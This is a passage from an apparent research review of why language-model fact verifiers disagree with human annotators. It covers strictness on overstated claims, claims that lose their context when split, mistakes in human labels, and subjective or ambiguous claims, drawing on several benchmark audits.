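Studies that include unsupported claims often find the opposite problem, with verifiers accepting claims they should reject. In Godbole and Jia's comparison, judges were more than ten points worse on unsupported claims than on supported ones in nine of the fourteen sets. In Min and colleagues' study, most of the ChatGPT verifier's mistakes were also wrong acceptances. With retrieved passages, it scored InstructGPT's biographies at 47.6%, compared with 42.5% from the human labels. Without passages, when it relied on memory, it scored them at 82.1%.

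Wang and colleagues tested more recent models with ForceBench, the set of careful and stronger claims that includes the Ebola example. Each pair consists of a claim that a passage supports and a slightly reworded claim that goes too far. The rewording changes a number, a date, the scope, the degree of certainty, or the relation between two things. For example, one passage says that taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is "associated with" a risk of disorders in the child, and the stronger claim says that the drug results in that risk. Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs, with a kappa of 0.78 on whether to accept them, and the final test has 198 pairs.

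Qwen 3.6 Flash, GLM 5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged both claims in every pair. A model passes a pair if it gives the careful claim a higher score than the stronger one. When asked only whether the passage supported the claim, the models failed 374 of 792 judgments (47.2%). When asked whether the passage justified the full strength of the claim, they failed 194 (24.5%). With the first question, they did best on changes of relation, perhaps because words like "causes" are easy to notice. Changes to numbers, dates and certainty were harder.

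The 47.2% includes ties, in which a model accepts or rejects both claims, as well as unreadable replies and refusals, so it is not the share of overstated claims that the models accepted. The published averages imply that ties and such replies account for all but one of the 194 failures with the stricter prompt. The paper doesn't report how many of the ties were acceptances of both claims, so excessive strictness could explain many of the failures.

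Ties also make the comparison with simpler programs misleading. A program that only counted shared words failed on 32.8% of pairs, fewer than the models did with the simple question. But its score can take many values, so it rarely ties, while the models had to choose among a few labels.

The prompt gave the models no new facts about the passage, yet the number of failures fell by almost half. In many of these cases, the models could evidently detect the difference between the two claims but did not treat it as important when asked a general question. This suggests leniency more than an inability to read qualifiers, though a more specific question may also make a model read more carefully. The researchers chose these passages to be difficult, so the failure rate on a natural mix of claims is unknown.

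### What changes strictness

Instructions are the most direct way to change a judge's standard. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction*, which compares clinical claims with quotations, must answer "contradicted" if the quotation contradicts even one point, however much of the rest it supports. It must also choose the verdict that gives the claim less credit, but only when it truly can't decide between two. An annotator who resolved such ties in the claim's favour would disagree with the judge on exactly those cases, even if neither misread the quotation.

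*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) uses a prompt for checking legal citations under which ambiguous or indirect references generally count against a citation. The same prompt tells the model to consider whether the cited text supports the point "explicitly or implicitly". A model could accept or reject an indirect reference depending on which instruction it gave more weight. Xie and colleagues noticed that their models were sometimes too strict, and wrote a version of their prompt requesting a "less strict, open-minded" judgment.

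How a study merges labels has a similar effect. *InsightRAG* (2026), a paper on automatically writing scientific surveys, has a judge choose between full, partial and no support, then reports full and partial support together as Supported. A strict judge that downgrades a claim from full to partial support would get the same score as a lenient one. In *Peerify*, GPT-5-mini answered Partially Supported for 9.5% of the claims extracted from papers. These answers were more than half of its errors, and merging the labels as *InsightRAG* does would remove them all.

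Merging categories of human labels can also create disagreements. In two of their datasets, Xie and colleagues counted the annotators' "partially supported" labels as true. A judge that requires full support will disagree with those merged labels even if it interpreted the evidence as the annotators did.

Worked examples can convey a standard that is hard to describe. Seo and colleagues tested 12 general-purpose models with and without nine examples in the prompt, using a dataset they had cleaned by removing ambiguous claims and correcting wrong labels. The examples improved macro F1 for 11 of the models, and o1 with examples had the best overall score. Seo and colleagues suspect that verification has too many special cases for a short instruction to cover. The examples may have taught the models to reason better, or they may have shown them how closely a passage has to match a claim. It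 isn't possible to tell which from the overall scores. Reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately would help, because a change in strictness should reduce one and increase the other.

Shah and colleagues saw a much larger effect in one model. In their pilot, they scored each judge by the share of outdated citations it caught minus the share of correct citations it wrongly flagged. The correct citations were to the same documents, but at an earlier date. Qwen 2.5 32B, the open model that rejected old standards whatever the date, scored −2 points when given both documents and 79 with two worked examples. Claude Opus 4.5, tested on 24 of the replacements, rose only from 71 to 75. The examples seem to have shown Qwen that it had to compare dates, which Claude mostly did already.

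Training can also make a judge less cautious. In DebateCV, a verifier cited by Pavlíček and colleagues, two models argue for opposite verdicts and a third decides. Without training, the third model tended to choose a neutral verdict even when the evidence was decisive. Training it on artificial debates corrected this. For judges that produce a score, Godbole and Jia found that using a set of human-labeled claims to adjust the threshold consistently brought the overall rejection rate closer to the annotators'. This needs no retraining, but it doesn't change the scores, so the misreadings remain.

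A strict procedure can be useful if another judge handles the claims it declines. Pavlíček and colleagues built one that uses two model calls to propose quotations for and against a claim. A program checks that the quotations are genuine, and another model call assesses each one with its intended side hidden. The program then derives a verdict from the remaining quotations. On its own, this procedure declined almost half of the 300 claims and matched only 153 to 164 labels, although 77% to 81% of its definite verdicts were correct. Replacing the 9-billion-parameter judge's answers with these definite verdicts, where available, raised the number of matches from 186 to 195.

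Taking the majority verdict from five runs of the same judge, with the passages in a different order each time, reached 196 at a similar cost. The extra roles therefore had no advantage over repetition for this judge.

### Newer and older models

None of these studies gave the same test to FActScore's ChatGPT and a model from 2026, so comparisons across the whole period are indirect. The pilot by Shah and colleagues comes closest because it includes the older Qwen 2.5 32B. Given both documents and no worked examples, GPT-5.5 scored 96 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92, compared with −2 for Qwen. Gemma 4 26B scored 67 with fewer parameters than Qwen, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. These results are for one narrow task, but they suggest that newer models are much better at comparing dates when the instructions don't explicitly tell them to.

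There is less evidence of progress on strictness. The four models in Wang and colleagues' test were all recent, and their results still depended heavily on how the prompt described support. The test included no older models, so it can't show whether this dependence has weakened. A newer judge may need less help reading a passage, but its users still have to specify how closely the passage must match the claim.

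## Claims that lose their context

A verifier can read its passages correctly and still disagree with annotators because the claim is incomplete. An *incomplete claim* can't be judged on its own because a program dropped a referent, date or condition when it split the text. Annotators who see the original sentence can fill in what is missing, but a verifier that sees only the claim has to guess, so they may judge different statements.

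### What goes wrong in splitting

The simplest piece of context a claim can lose is the name of its subject. *CREDENCE* (2026), a rule-based method for splitting claims, uses the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein publishing special relativity in 1905 and receiving the Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" leaves "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which is true only if "he" means Einstein. A program can repair this by copying the name from the other half of the sentence.

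A lost condition is harder to detect because the remaining claim looks complete. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more". The original answer said this could happen if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. Zerong and colleagues describe a similar loss in a claim that chest wall irradiation is informative after "mastectomy and negative node breast cancer". Splitting it produced one claim about mastectomy and another about negative node cancer. If the treatment is informative only for patients with both, the split changes the original meaning.

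Several claims can also depend on one false premise, as did the two that annotators marked Irrelevant in the Ylona Garcia biography. A verifier checking such claims one at a time could reasonably accept them. About 14% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies and 10% in ChatGPT's were marked Irrelevant, and Min and colleagues found that nearly all of these depended on an earlier unsupported claim.

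The opposite mistake is to leave two facts in one claim. About 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so a claim that isn't split enough can easily be only partly right. An annotator might accept it for its main point while the verifier rejects it over a date. Splitting further doesn't always help, and there is no obvious place to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split by state, and then split again until one of the claims is "California exists".

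### One badly split sentence

Suppose a chatbot writes about an invented orchestra: "The Halden Philharmonic owns its instruments, but it would lose its hall if the city withdrew its grant." A program splits this into two claims, "The Halden Philharmonic owns its instruments" and "It would lose its hall".

According to the orchestra's encyclopedia page, the lease on the hall ends if the city's grant does, and the council has renewed the grant until 2034. The annotator sees the whole sentence, finds the line about the lease, and labels the second claim Supported. The verifier receives only "It would lose its hall" and returns Not Supported because the grant is secure for years. Both verdicts are reasonable, since the annotator and the verifier judged different statements.

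Replacing the pronoun with the orchestra's name gives "The Halden Philharmonic would lose its hall", but the verifier and the human annotators still disagree. They both label the claim Supported only when it also includes the condition, as in "The Halden Philharmonic would lose its hall if the city withdrew its grant."

### How many claims are incomplete

Two of the 30 verifier errors in Min and colleagues' study were context-dependent, which probably understates the problem. The claim-by-claim tests of the verifier used claims that annotators had already revised, splitting 18% of InstructGPT's claims further and merging 34%. In ordinary use, nobody revises the claims first. Some merges may only have removed needless detail, so the 34% isn't a count of incomplete claims, but it suggests that the model split too finely more often than too coarsely.

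Liu and colleagues took answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to 14 randomly chosen prompts and split them into claims with SAFE, a pipeline that also rewrites claims to resolve vague references. Four annotators read all 451 claims and found 12.7% incomplete. Of these, 51% lacked a condition, 38% had an ambiguous name or term, and 6% made a comparison with one side missing. Replacing only pronouns and names would therefore miss more than half of the incomplete claims. If the claims were independent, the 95% interval for the 12.7% would be roughly 10% to 16%, but they come from only 14 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

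Other checks give different rates, partly because they cover different faults. *VetScore* (2026), which verifies long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 random segments. Eleven were badly split, but only two of them had an unresolved reference. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed the scores by an average of 0.07 for the affected segments and 0.006 across all 120. Zerong and colleagues examined 50 split claims from the FactLens dataset, and one annotator judged that 38 (76%) had kept their meaning. A second annotator found more errors, and the two agreed on only 36 of the 50.

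#### The 42% filter

The largest figure comes from Seo and colleagues, who screened out roughly 42% of the examples in a collection drawn from 14 benchmarks. They used Llama 3.1 405B to sort the statements into verifiable, ambiguous and unverifiable.

The figure depends heavily on this filter. Seo and colleagues tuned it for precision to get a set of clearly verifiable claims, accepting that it would discard some good ones. It also removed opinions, which are not incomplete. Because the model was not given the documents, it could reject a statement even when the documents made clear what "this" or "he" referred to. In a follow-up with 100 examples from each benchmark, the filter removed 626 of the 1,400. The share ranged from 6% for Reveal to 85% for RAGTruth, so the overall percentage also depends on the mix of benchmarks.

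A different model could find a very different number of incomplete claims. When Liu and colleagues asked three models to identify such claims, each model's agreement with the human annotators was low (average kappa 0.33).

#### Counting changed verdicts

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only if restoring it would change the verdict. For example, "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" doesn't name the court, but only the US Supreme Court fits the rest of the claim. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he was speaking only about electric vehicles, a search could find him opposing regulation in another field, and the verifier would wrongly reject the claim.

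One test used claims that four methods had extracted from Microsoft Copilot's answers. GPT-4o wrote the fullest possible version of each claim, and the verifier searched for evidence and gave a verdict on both versions. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and search engine. In 6.5% to 8.2% of cases, the original claim passed and the fuller one failed. The reverse happened in 4.4% to 5.9%.

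These figures probably overstate the effect of lost context. A fuller claim contains more details that a search may not confirm, so it can fail verification even if the shorter claim was clear. The comparison also used a separate search for each version and did not rerun any claim to measure how often verdicts change by chance.

### Rewriting claims to stand alone

The usual remedy is to have a language model add the missing context to each claim, which is called decontextualization. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, require that the rewritten claim identify the right people, events and conditions, and that it add as little as possible, so that many documents can still support it. For instance, "Ann Jansson" alone is ambiguous, because a biography of the Swedish footballer may include an athletics medal that belongs to a namesake. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough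 to tell them apart. Adding her date of birth would make the claim harder to support, since many articles about her won't mention it.

Gunjal and Durrett tested rewriting on 726 human-labeled claims from biographies of people who share a name. The reported percentages imply that 610 claims were labeled Supported and 116 Not Supported. A small model checked each claim against the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. The table compares results for the original claims with results for three ways of rewriting them.

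| Claims | Accuracy, all 726 | Accuracy, 610 Supported | Accuracy, 116 Not Supported | Supported claims rejected on every page, as a share of all 726 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 1.8% |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 3.9% |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 2.8% |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 4.8% |

All three rewriting methods improved agreement with the human labels, which is good evidence that missing context had caused some of the disagreements. The gain is probably larger here than it would be elsewhere, because every claim was about someone with a namesake. But most of the errors on unsupported claims remained. Even the molecular facts method got only 45 of the 116 right, compared with 26 without rewriting.

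With molecular facts, supported claims that the model could not match to any page rose from 1.8% to 4.8% of the total (last column). The extra words evidently made some correct claims harder to confirm.

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) measured how rewriting claims changes scores on biographies by 12 language models. With FActScore's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA verifier, the average score rose from 33.0% for bare claims to 46.0% for rewritten ones. In a version of the experiment that paired each bare claim with its rewritten form, about 19% of verdicts changed, mostly from unsupported to supported. Nearly half of the changes to supported involved replacing a pronoun. For example, the verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim with Susan Sarandon's name in place of "She".

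This was partly a weakness of the verifier. FActScore's prompt already names the subject of the biography, so a more capable model should have been able to work out who "she" was. Wanner and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so the 13-point rise doesn't show that the rewritten claims gave more accurate scores.

### When the added context changes the claim

A rewritten claim can contain facts that the original did not. If a program expands the claim about the orchestra to "The Halden Philharmonic, founded in 1921, would lose its hall if the city withdrew its grant", a verifier may reject it over the founding date. The annotator labeled only the claim about the hall, so the rewriting would create a new disagreement.

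Gunjal and Durrett measured this risk with artificial evidence. One claim was that an album was released in 2018, and the rewritten version added that it was a compilation. Gunjal and Durrett had a language model write an article that supported the release date but didn't mention that the album was a compilation. Across 812 claims, such evidence changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for 3.9% of the claims rewritten with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% of those rewritten with the simple prompt. Some of the added details were necessary to make the claim clear. After reading the cases, they judged that 1.7% and 9.6% of claims, respectively, had received too much information. Ordinary evidence might expose this fault less often, since the artificial evidence was designed to expose it.

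Liu and colleagues rewrite a claim if any of three models labels it incomplete, which catches 89% of the incomplete claims that humans had found. They accept the extra false alarms because a complete claim should remain correct after rewriting. But if the rewriting adds a detail that the evidence doesn't mention, a correct verdict can become wrong.

The added detail can also be false. In one of Wanner and colleagues' examples, the claim was that the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera "began his wrestling career". The rewriting model added another wrestler's legal name as if it were his, and the verifier rejected a claim it had previously accepted. In another example, the claim was that Prince Daniel of Sweden belongs to the royal family. The model added that he is a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, and the verifier then accepted the claim. Wanner and colleagues present this as a case where context helped,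 but Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the verifier reached the right verdict on the original claim by overlooking an error in the rewritten one.

Metropolitansky and Larson criticize Gunjal and Durrett's method for relying on the model's memory to identify ambiguous names. Their own method, Claimify, uses only the question and surrounding text, and puts inferred details in brackets. It skips a sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on its meaning. GPT-4o classified 99.0% of Claimify's claims as following from the source text, compared with 89.1% for Wanner and colleagues' prompt. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also prompts the model to stop when the context can't resolve an ambiguity. Skipping such claims avoids invented context, but it can also raise measured accuracy without improving the verifier, because the hardest claims are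 no longer in the test.

### Keeping the claim and its context apart

Another approach is to provide the context without adding it to the claim being judged. Wanner and colleagues gave the judging model both versions and asked it to verify only the short one. This corrected the verdict on Fuerza Guerrera. Compared with judging the short claims alone, it changed 16.5% of verdicts to supported and only 0.5% to unsupported. The context may have resolved real ambiguities, but it may also have made the model more lenient, as happened when several models in the Japanese benchmark read the full answer. Human labels would be needed to tell how much each effect contributed.

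*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a method that divides a claim into questions such as who, what and when, then rescores the retrieved evidence against the full claim. The method avoids generating new text.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores dates and conditions as separate labels attached to a central fact. For a sentence about France's population, the central fact is the figure of 64.5 million, and the labels record that it applies to 2026 and excludes overseas departments. The judging model receives all three parts together and marks which are wrong, so an incorrect year doesn't make the whole claim count as unsupported.

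They compared TriQua with VeriScore, which keeps such details inside a single claim, on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had labeled. Across five judging models, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, and VeriScore's by 8.7 to 9.0. The improvement is consistent but small. Since the comparison uses one score per biography, it doesn't show how often the verifier and the annotators agreed on individual claims.

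## Mistakes in the human labels

A verifier can also disagree with a human label because the label is wrong. An *annotation mistake* is a label that the annotator would withdraw after rechecking the evidence. A label that the annotator would still defend does not count as a mistake, even if most people would choose a different one.

Some labels are wrong because the annotator overlooked evidence. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, one generated sentence says that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives the same ages, but the human annotator answered "no support". The researchers found that annotators sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage.

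Annotators can also misread names, for example by rejecting a supported claim about the cellist Ilse Marek after reading about her namesake, the painter.

An annotator who misunderstands the instructions may rely on outside knowledge. The TREC judges sometimes gave "full support" to sentences that the passage did not support, and the researchers suspect the judges were drawing on what they already knew about the topic.

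Other mistakes are clerical. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng et al., 2024) includes a case in which an annotator justified a label by writing that "the speaker does not understand". The text was about Jesuits in Asia and had no speaker, so the annotator had probably mixed up two items.

### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

Two annotators may have good reasons for choosing different labels, so disagreement doesn't show that either made a mistake. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. It uses the word "error" only when an annotator did not follow the instructions, for example because of fatigue or a shortcut such as labeling by keyword. The annotator isn't at fault if the instructions leave the answer open or the data don't contain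 enough information. Retraining annotators can reduce errors but won't fix unclear instructions. High agreement doesn't rule out errors, because annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong label.

Asking annotators to label the same items again can reveal errors, but few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported how consistent annotators were with their own earlier labels.

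Weber-Genzel and colleagues checked human labels for errors in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. These answers correspond roughly to Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Information. Four annotators labeled 500 items, sometimes giving an item more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. This produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the pairs for each item, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it reaffirmed their own reason.

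For example, one text says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the statement to be checked is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators said the text doesn't settle this because it gives no maximum. Another chose contradiction, giving the reason that the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5", but rejected this reason in the second round. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a vote among those three would have kept the label even though the annotator who chose it had withdrawn it.

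The annotators did not reaffirm 221 of their 1,933 pairs (11%). Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. This figure seems to include every item with at least one pair that was not reaffirmed, because only 129 of the 878 distinct labels meet their stricter definition of an error. Both figures are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary data, since all 500 items came from cases on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

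The method has two weaknesses. Annotators saw everyone's reasons in the second round, so some may have changed their minds about a debatable item instead of noticing a mistake. Annotators can also stand by a label that others reject. Most of the other annotators did not accept 118 of the pairs with the "neither" label, but the annotators who wrote those pairs reaffirmed 92 of them. Self-review may therefore find fewer mistakes among Not Enough Information labels.

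*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model to the same two rounds to estimate how difficult each item is and how much each annotator consistently differs from the others.

### How Seo and colleagues found 117 mistakes

With an existing benchmark, auditors usually have to judge other people's labels. Seo and colleagues wanted to find the mistakes without rereading every claim, and proceeded as follows:

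1. They started with 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, each with its document. About half had the label Supported.
2. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim. At least one contradicted the human label on 40% of the claims, or about 700.
3. GPT-4o-mini checked the models' reasoning with three separate prompts. These asked whether the reasoning covered every part of the claim, whether the verdict followed from it, and whether each step was sound. Only 344 claims passed all three checks.
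4. Five of the authors shared these cases, two to each, and judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable.

The two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the cases in the first round. They then reviewed 106 cases where they had disagreed about the reasoning but neither had seen anything debatable, and 65 where they had disagreed only about whether the case was debatable.

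After the revisions, the human label was judged wrong in 117 cases and the model wrong in 68. The other 159 cases were ambiguous, for reasons such as vague wording. Of the 68 model errors, 32 came from missing a fine detail of the claim and 25 from misinterpreting the evidence.

The 117 mistakes make up 6.7% of the 1,749 claims and 34% of the cases the annotators read. Seo and colleagues warn against treating their figures as error rates for the original datasets, because they had filtered out unclear claims and balanced the labels.

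The table shows how correcting the mistakes and removing the ambiguous claims changed the numbers of Supported and Not Supported claims. It lists the six datasets in which the number of Supported claims rose.

| Dataset | Supported, before and after | Not Supported, before and after | Removed as ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 47 → 62 | 47 → 21 | 12 |
| ClaimVerify | 50 → 57 | 50 → 35 | 8 |
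| ExpertQA | 50 → 57 | 50 → 29 | 14 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 50 → 56 | 50 → 31 | 13 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 50 → 56 | 50 → 33 | 11 |
| CoverBench | 134 → 139 | 131 → 99 | 27 |
| Eight other datasets | 495 → 471 | 495 → 445 | 74 |

Most corrections changed Not Supported to Supported. Across all 14 datasets, the number of Supported claims rose by 21 or 22 (the published rows and total differ by one). Removing ambiguous claims can't increase this number, so the rise must come from corrections, and at least 69 of the 117 corrections must have changed a label to Supported.

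The true number is probably between 70 and 90. It depends on how many of the ambiguous claims were originally labeled Supported, since further corrections toward Supported must have offset the removal of those claims. OpenAI's o1 model labeled about 136 of the 159 ambiguous claims Supported, but its macro F1 against the original labels was only 9.4%. A score that low is possible only if at most about 40 of the original labels were Supported.

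Overlooked evidence would explain this direction. An annotator who misses the deciding sentence labels the claim Not Supported, and a model can then quote that sentence. The method may also be better at finding this kind of mistake, because an annotator can easily check a quotation but has to read the whole document to confirm that nothing supports a claim.

### Mistakes that people and models share

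Seo and colleagues did not reread the roughly 1,050 claims on which all four models matched the human label, or the 350 or so disputed claims that failed GPT-4o-mini's checks. They say preliminary experiments suggested few problems among the claims they left out. But if 3% of the 1,050 undisputed labels are wrong, that adds about 31 mistakes to the 117. Rereading a random sample of the undisputed claims would give an estimate of their error rate.

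*DeepFact* provides a direct count of shared mistakes. Its researchers asked specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports on subjects in which they had published. Hidden among the claims were 143 with known answers. The researchers had introduced an error into 120 of these and had checked the other 23 against their cited sources. An agent built on GPT-4.1 then judged the same claims, and the experts reviewed its reasoning where it disagreed with them. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

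| Expert's first label | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (87 claims) | 64 | 23, of which the expert changed 4 to the wrong label |
| Wrong (56 claims) | 40, of which the expert corrected 32 | 16, none of them corrected |

The agent made 16 of the same 56 mistakes as the experts (29%), so an audit of disagreements could have found at most 40. Using four models, as Seo and colleagues did, should reduce the number of missed mistakes because one model's disagreement is enough to flag a claim.

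The experts' initial accuracy was 60.8%, but this is a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary claims, because 84% of the hidden claims contained a planted error. Only 23 of the claims were correct, so in at least 33 of their 56 mistakes the experts must have failed to reject an altered claim. These mistakes were mostly in the opposite direction from those in Seo and colleagues' audit. When people look for a false sentence in a long, plausible report and overlook something, they usually accept the sentence.

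After two more rounds with stronger agents, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. No comparison group reviewed its labels without an agent, so some of the gain may have come from the experts rechecking their labels.

### Annotators who read the model's reasoning

In *DeepFact*, there were 23 claims where the experts were right and the agent was wrong. After reading the agent's reasoning, the experts gave up their correct label on 4 of these claims, or 17% (95% interval: 7% to 37%). They were working in their own fields and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

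Seo and colleagues' annotators may have been easier to persuade. They spent about four minutes on each example, and some of the documents were long or written for experts. The form asked them whether the model's reasoning was correct, not which label they would have chosen.

As their main safeguard, Seo and colleagues counted a label as mistaken only if both annotators accepted the reasoning and found nothing debatable. This should have moved many doubtful corrections into the ambiguous group. But both annotators read the same argument, so it could have misled them both. When Seo and colleagues compared models on the corrected benchmark, they also left out the four that had flagged the claims. The corrections changed the ranking of the remaining models.

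*DeepFact* tested a stricter rule that changed a label only if an expert and a second agent both accepted the correction. The rule made little difference, raising accuracy from 86% to 88% in one round and lowering it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the next. The paper also plans a new expert review whenever corrections have changed more than 5% of the benchmark's verdicts, because repeated corrections could fit the labels to the verifiers' style of reasoning.

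### Giving disputed labels to a fresh judge

Another safeguard is to have someone new judge the disputed claims without seeing either side's answer. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* comes close. A second person reassessed, from scratch, 537 disputes between GPT-4o and the original human judges, about 15 from each of 36 topics. The researchers call the study unbiased but don't specify what this person knew about the earlier labels.

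The table compares the results with the disputes in the other two studies. The TREC rows differ in whether the original judges had seen GPT-4o's label before choosing their own.

| Disputed cases | How the dispute was settled | Human label right or matched | Model right or matched | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, label not shown (about 330) | New human judge | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| TREC, label shown (about 210) | New human judge | 37% | 52% | 11% |
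| Seo and colleagues (344) | Two authors who read the model's reasoning | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| *DeepFact*, first audit (63) | Known answers | 37% | 63% | – |

In all three studies, the model was judged correct in about 60% of the disputes that were resolved in favor of one side. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the researchers chose their cases so differently. Seo and colleagues considered only disputes in which GPT-4o-mini had approved the model's reasoning, and most of the *DeepFact* claims contained planted errors.

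The TREC result may reflect how strict the judges were as much as any mistakes they made. GPT-4o tended to give more credit than the original judges, and the new judge labeled half of the disputed sentences "full support". A lenient new judge would agree with GPT-4o more often even if the original judges had read every passage carefully. It would take several new judges to tell how much of the result reflects one person's standard.

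The two TREC rows also offer evidence on whether seeing a model's answer influences people. The original judges matched GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 assessments made from scratch, and on 72% of 4,165 made after seeing its label. The topics differed, which could account for some of the increase. Seeing the label may also have helped judges notice evidence they would have missed. But if they had overruled GPT-4o only when it was clearly wrong, the new judge should have sided with them much more often when they had seen its label. The new judge sided with them 37% of the time in those cases, compared with 31% when they had worked from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance.

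*DeepFact* also audits its strongest verifier's disagreements with existing benchmarks. For Factcheck-Bench, experts relabeled disputed claims blind, and the verifier's estimated accuracy rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. For SciFact, the researchers compared the disputed labels with the evidence supplied in the dataset, and the estimate rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. In both cases, they stopped counting more than 60% of the disagreements as verifier errors. Annotation mistakes account for a much smaller share of the disagreements, because that figure also includes subjective claims, unclear claims and cases that nobody could resolve.

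Wrong human labels caused a much smaller share of the disagreements in the smaller samples described earlier. Min and colleagues blamed the annotator for one of 30 disagreements, and Xie and colleagues found a false label in 11 of 135. Their verifiers had to find their own evidence and often failed, whereas Seo and colleagues' models received the right document with every claim. If 50 labels in a benchmark are wrong and a verifier repeats none of those mistakes, the wrong labels account for a fifth of the disagreements when the verifier makes 200 errors of its own, but half when it makes 50.

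### Using models as coders

Usmanova and colleagues used two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead of people to classify 40 errors sampled from their four datasets. Each model independently classified every case as a model error, an annotation mistake or debatable. The two models agreed on 72% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.55. Both classified 38% of the cases, or about 15, as annotation mistakes or debatable. For a random sample, the 95% interval would be 24% to 53%.

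This figure combines mistakes with debatable cases, so it doesn't show how many labels were mistaken. The one example of a mistake that Usmanova and colleagues print is doubtful. The claim is that a company lobbied against safety regulation, and the label is Conflicting Evidence, although the evidence presents only one side. They write in a note that the labeling scheme conflates two decisions, which by Harvey and colleagues' definitions would be a fault in the instructions rather than an error by the annotator. Usmanova and colleagues also write that annotation issues account for most failures in all four datasets, but the 38% figure doesn't support this.

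Model coders may also favor the verdicts of other models. In the TREC study, Llama 3.1 405B judged the same 537 disputes as the new human judge. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 when the original judges had not seen GPT-4o's label and 0.46 when they had, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for the new human judge. Its agreement with the original judges was below chance in both groups. Llama may have been right in many of these cases, but using it instead of a person to settle the disputes would have made GPT-4o look considerably better. Usmanova and colleagues describe no human check of the two Claude models' coding. Seo and colleagues took a similar risk by using GPT-4o-mini to check the reasoning of four models, including GPT-4o, though people made the final decisions.

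Models can still help people find mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well each annotator's reason supported its label. Of the 100 labels it rated lowest, 46 were errors that the annotators themselves had identified, compared with about 15 expected by chance. The best ranking based on the other annotators' judgments found 47. Because more than half of the labels GPT-4 flagged were not errors, a person would still need to check them.

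In *Peerify*, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled claims from peer reviews by reading the authors' replies, and a human tie-breaker chose the label when the models disagreed. On 300 claims that two people had also labeled, the final labels matched the human consensus 90.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. The 90.3% isn't the accuracy of the two models alone, because the tie-breaker decided about 40% of all the claims. Since this was a labeling task, it also doesn't test how fairly models settle disputes between a person and another model.

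## Subjective and ambiguous claims

Correcting a human label makes sense only if the claim has a right answer, and some claims don't have one. A *subjective claim* depends on taste or values, so no passage can settle it. A claim is *ambiguous* if careful judges can reach different verdicts on it given the same passage and instructions. Seo and colleagues found more ambiguous claims (159) than wrong labels in their audit.

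### What would settle the dispute

PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Chadwick Boseman "became an African American pioneer", and two of Min and colleagues' annotators disagreed about the claim. Boseman's Wikipedia page quotes a *Guardian* writer, Steve Rose, who said much the same. The quotation shows what Rose thought, but whether Boseman was a pioneer is a value judgment. PerplexityAI also copied Rose's prediction that Boseman's achievements would prove "heroic" and presented it as fact. A verifier that looks for matching text would probably accept that claim because the words are on the page, but an annotator labeled it Not-supported. If PerplexityAI had attributed both opinions to Rose, the claims would be factual and the page would support them.

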